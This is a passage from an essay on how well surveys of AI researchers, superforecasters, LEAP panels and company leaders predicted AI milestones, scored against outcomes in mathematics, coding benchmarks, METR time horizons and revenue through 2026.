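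The table below shows Alexander's own comparison of dates for ten of the tasks. It gives the median forecast year for a 50% chance of achieving each task and his 2023 judgement of when it was achieved. The last two rows include more recent results.

| Task | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
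| Write simple Python code from a specification | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer factual questions that have no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Answer easily searchable factual questions | 2021 | 2026 or 2027 | 2022 |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2020 | 2025 | open in 2023 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | open in 2023 |
| Fold laundry | 2021 or 2022 | 2027 | open in 2023 |
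| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Produce publishable theorems | 2066 | 2037 | 2026, on a generous reading |

The Putnam result comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose model DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam. The best human entrant scored 90.

The errors in the 2016 forecasts went in both directions. *Language models surprised us* reports that progress in games and robotics was slower than the researchers expected, while progress in language, including programming, was faster. Levermore noticed the same pattern. The researchers' average was good partly because these errors cancelled out.

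Alexander counts six tasks that came sooner than forecast and six that came later, but his table shows at least eight late ones if a delay of half a year counts. It is also uncertain whether some tasks have been achieved. He marks 11 as achieved in his table for the 2016 survey but only nine in his table for 2022, which lists transcribing speech and building a 3D model from a video as still open. Levermore's total is in between. With only 32 tasks, two disputed cases are enough to make the panel look slightly pessimistic instead of slightly optimistic.

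### How the dates moved between surveys

The 2022 survey repeated the questions with mostly new respondents. By Alexander's count, nine tasks had happened by mid-2023, before their 2022 forecast dates. No task could have been late by then, because the earliest of those dates was 2024.

The nine tasks achieved early are still evidence of a real error. If each of the 32 tasks had a 10% chance of being achieved by mid-2023, about three should have been. Alexander reports that eight of the nine fell outside the respondents' stated ranges.

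AI had already reached some of the milestones before the 2022 survey began. Pluribus, a poker program, beat top professionals in 2019, but respondents expected AI to reach that level in 2027. They expected AI to write simple Python code and group unfamiliar images in 2025, though it had done both in 2021. Respondents may have found it odd to see finished tasks on a survey and assumed they had misread the question. But they also expected waits of four to ten years for tasks that ChatGPT completed three months after the survey, which weakens this explanation because nobody had achieved those tasks when they answered.

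The 2022 panel was also poor at predicting the order in which AI would achieve the tasks. Alexander puts the correlation between the predicted and actual order at 0.1 to 0.2. The panel expected Angry Birds to come first, but AI had still not achieved it when Alexander wrote.

His explanation is that researchers give waits that sound reasonable, such as five to ten years for a task of medium difficulty, no matter when someone asks. Between 2016 and 2022, 27 of the 32 dates moved later, and the median date moved three years later. That is halfway between the six-year shift expected if researchers always gave the same wait and the zero shift expected if they had settled dates in mind and learned nothing new.

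Guessing could explain why the first survey looked so accurate and the second so poor. A respondent who guessed in 2016 that AI would be able to write history essays in seven years would have been exactly right, while one who guessed three years in 2022 would have been wrong.

Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 survey's forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016 and found that 15 were still later and only three were earlier. Over the same seven years, the forecast date for HLMI, meaning machines that can do everything, moved 14 years earlier. Someone who based their HLMI date on their views about particular tasks would not answer like this.

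Between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, forecasts for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later. The average change was one year. Among respondents who gave years, the expected wait for a bestselling novel fell by about six years, one of the clearest changes. The expected wait for publishable theorems barely changed (−0.1 years, with an interval from −7 to 7).

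### Mathematics

AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2023 expected mathematics to be one of the last things AI would master. They gave 33 of the survey's 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. The last two tasks on the paper's chart are proving publishable theorems, expected shortly before high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2047, and solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, expected shortly after it. Researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could do either.

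The open-problem task gives the machine a list of famous problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and requires it to solve one "without more input from humans". The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the next survey, from 2024. Its median date for such a solution was about 2054, according to Todd.

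In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, and a computer has checked the proof. Todd writes that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

The 2024 respondents expected a wait of about 30 years, but the milestone arrived in less than two, an error of 28 years or a factor of about 17. Early scoring doesn't explain the error, because a forecaster with a median of 30 years should give only a small probability to the first two. Even a single arrival that early is therefore strong evidence against the forecast.

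The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted its method after hearing about his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this. If he is right, the agents may have had some human help on that problem, which matters for scoring the task. But there are hundreds of other solutions, so it would be hard to argue that the task was still out of reach at the end of 2026.

The task about publishable theorems is harder to judge because the machine must also come up with the theorems. But a task counts as feasible if a lab could get a system to do it within a year, and a lab whose systems solve hundreds of open problems could probably get them to propose theorems in that time, so 2026 is a reasonable date.

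Other groups did better, though few did well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that when LEAP asked its experts in 2025 whether AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2040, a quarter of them gave a probability of 81% and another quarter gave only 30%. A forecast of 81% has a Brier score of 0.04, and one of 30% has a score of 0.49. Todd, who had published an article arguing that AGI might come by 2030, gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027 and calls his estimate "woefully off". He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making original discoveries. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the progress. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

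### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey, open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, in which 421 people predicted benchmark scores and other measures for the end of 2025. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, this score was already higher than the median end-of-2025 forecast among people who had answered before the announcement.

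At that point the group looked far too cautious. A year later, AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* judged the combined forecast "about right on benchmarks", too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The two judgments differ partly because people who answered after the announcement raised their forecasts, and partly because the first was made after one milestone had been reached early and the second after all the dates had passed.

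The typical respondent expected machines to be better than people at every cognitive task by 2030. The AI Futures Project suggests that, taken naively, good benchmark forecasts support this date. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. The group with later dates did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. If both groups predict next year's benchmark scores equally well, we can't use those scores to tell which group is right about 2030. The two groups seem to disagree about whether high scores will lead to machines that can do whole jobs.

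LEAP's forecasts cover a longer period. In October 2026 Todd, a member of the panel, scored several of them along with some forecasts from other sources.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most panelists) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the panel's average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
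| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks assisted by AI, end of 2025 | about 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult programming-contest problems. The research group METR measures the time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI can complete 80% of the time. A task's length is the time it takes a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute told panelists that the time horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which raised the time horizon to 3 hours 6 minutes, more than the public's median forecast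 for the whole year.

The experts had expected the horizon to grow by a factor of 2.3 by December, and it grew by a factor of 2.1 in under three weeks. Part of this jump may reflect when METR tested a new model rather than a sudden gain. Still, the experts' forecast could only have come true if progress had almost stopped for the rest of the year. In October, Todd thought his own forecast of six hours was on track. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028, and the public in 2037.

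The figures for AI-assisted work are hard to interpret because LEAP's organisers later revised the starting figure from 2% to about 4.1%. Someone who saw 2% and predicted 4% expected the share to double. If the 5.7% comes from the revised series, the share actually grew by about 40%, so the panel may have overestimated the growth rate even though its forecast was too low.

Because Todd scored the forecasts for December in October, he could count those that AI had already beaten but not those it might still fail to reach. This matters little for benchmarks, because the best score so far can't go down. It matters more for revenue, where his own median forecast of $225 billion for all leading companies by the end of the year could turn out too high.

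He gives two reasons for his errors on benchmarks. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also underestimated how much scores rise when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. Many forecasters who read past scores off a linear graph could make the same mistake, and they would all forecast progress that is too slow.

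### Which group came closest

Todd ranks superforecasters and the public as the least accurate over those 18 months, followed by AI experts. All three groups underestimated the pace of AI progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

The 2022 persuasion tournament provides a check on the first part of this ranking. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's near-term questions in 2025. The experts had given AI an 8.6% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by that year, and the superforecasters had given it 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. On MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, the experts had given AI about a 21% chance of reaching the level it reached by June 2025, and the superforecasters about 9%. The experts were closer in both cases, but not by much. For the gold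 medal, their Brier score is 0.84 and the superforecasters' is 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible.

Superforecasters do not expect less progress than experts on every question. LEAP's superforecasters expected slightly more progress than its experts on METR's time horizon, and expected it to reach eight hours two years sooner. They may have learned from their earlier errors, or LEAP's panels may contain different people from the earlier ones.

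Forecasting skill seems to help less with AI than with other subjects. Alexander describes an analysis by Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the forecasting website Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. Grilo compared the site's forecasts with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula that estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened before. Metaculus beat the formula by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 on AI questions. Alexander says the gain on AI was only about half as large, but 0.88 is about 70% of 1.25. He notes that the AI questions may have been harder.

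Company leaders deserve less credit than their place in the ranking suggests. Todd's rule of thumb is that something they said would happen in six months took between six and 18. The delay was short in months, but the wait could be three times as long as they predicted. Their public statements are also vaguer than survey answers, so a scorer has more freedom in deciding what they predicted. And when progress is unusually fast, whoever predicts the most progress will look best. If progress had returned to its slower trend after 2024, the superforecasters would have looked prudent, and the company leaders would have seemed to be exaggerating to sell their products.

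The scenario *AI 2027*, which describes a very rapid route to superhuman AI, is a better test because its forecasts are specific. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts he considered. But it underestimated revenue, forecasting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

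Forecast accuracy has depended at least as much on the kind of question as on who was answering. In the past two years, almost everyone has underestimated AI revenue and AI progress in mathematics and coding. But in 2016 AI researchers were too optimistic about games and robots, and respondents to the 2025 survey overestimated public interest. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026, and he judges that they were right. Moving every AI forecast earlier would therefore be a mistake, because forecasts for a mathematics benchmark have been too late and those for a laundry robot too early.

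### Which question format came closer

Scoring could also show whether the fixed-probabilities or the fixed-years format gives better forecasts, but there is very little evidence so far. Levermore scored only the fixed-probabilities answers, because the shortest period in the fixed-years questions was ten years and those forecasts did not come due until the middle of 2026.

The few cases with published figures for both formats don't consistently favour either one. In 2016, people given fixed probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance on AI grouping unfamiliar images by about 2020, while people given fixed years and asked for probabilities put a 50% chance on it by 2026. Alexander judged that AI managed this in 2021, so the fixed-probabilities answer was much closer. But forecasts in the same format were too early for StarCraft, Angry Birds and laundry.

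The gap between the question formats is less consistent for narrow tasks than for HLMI. Levermore sampled ten of the 2016 tasks and found that the fixed-years answers were later for five, the same for three and earlier for two.

For one of those tasks, the verdict can depend heavily on a single judgement. In 2016 the median researcher who supplied years gave AI an even chance of composing a song good enough for the American Top 40 within ten years, while the median researcher who supplied probabilities gave it 27.5%. If a judge decides AI could do this by mid-2026, the fixed-probabilities answer scores 0.25 and the fixed-years answer 0.53. If the judge decides it could not, the scores are 0.25 and 0.08.

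A proper comparison would take the fixed-years answers for all 32 tasks, read the ten-year probability off each fixed-probabilities curve, and have several judges who haven't seen the forecasts decide which tasks were feasible by mid-2026. AI Impacts has already published the median answers from 2016, so most of the work would be judging the tasks. The result would not settle which format is better for HLMI.
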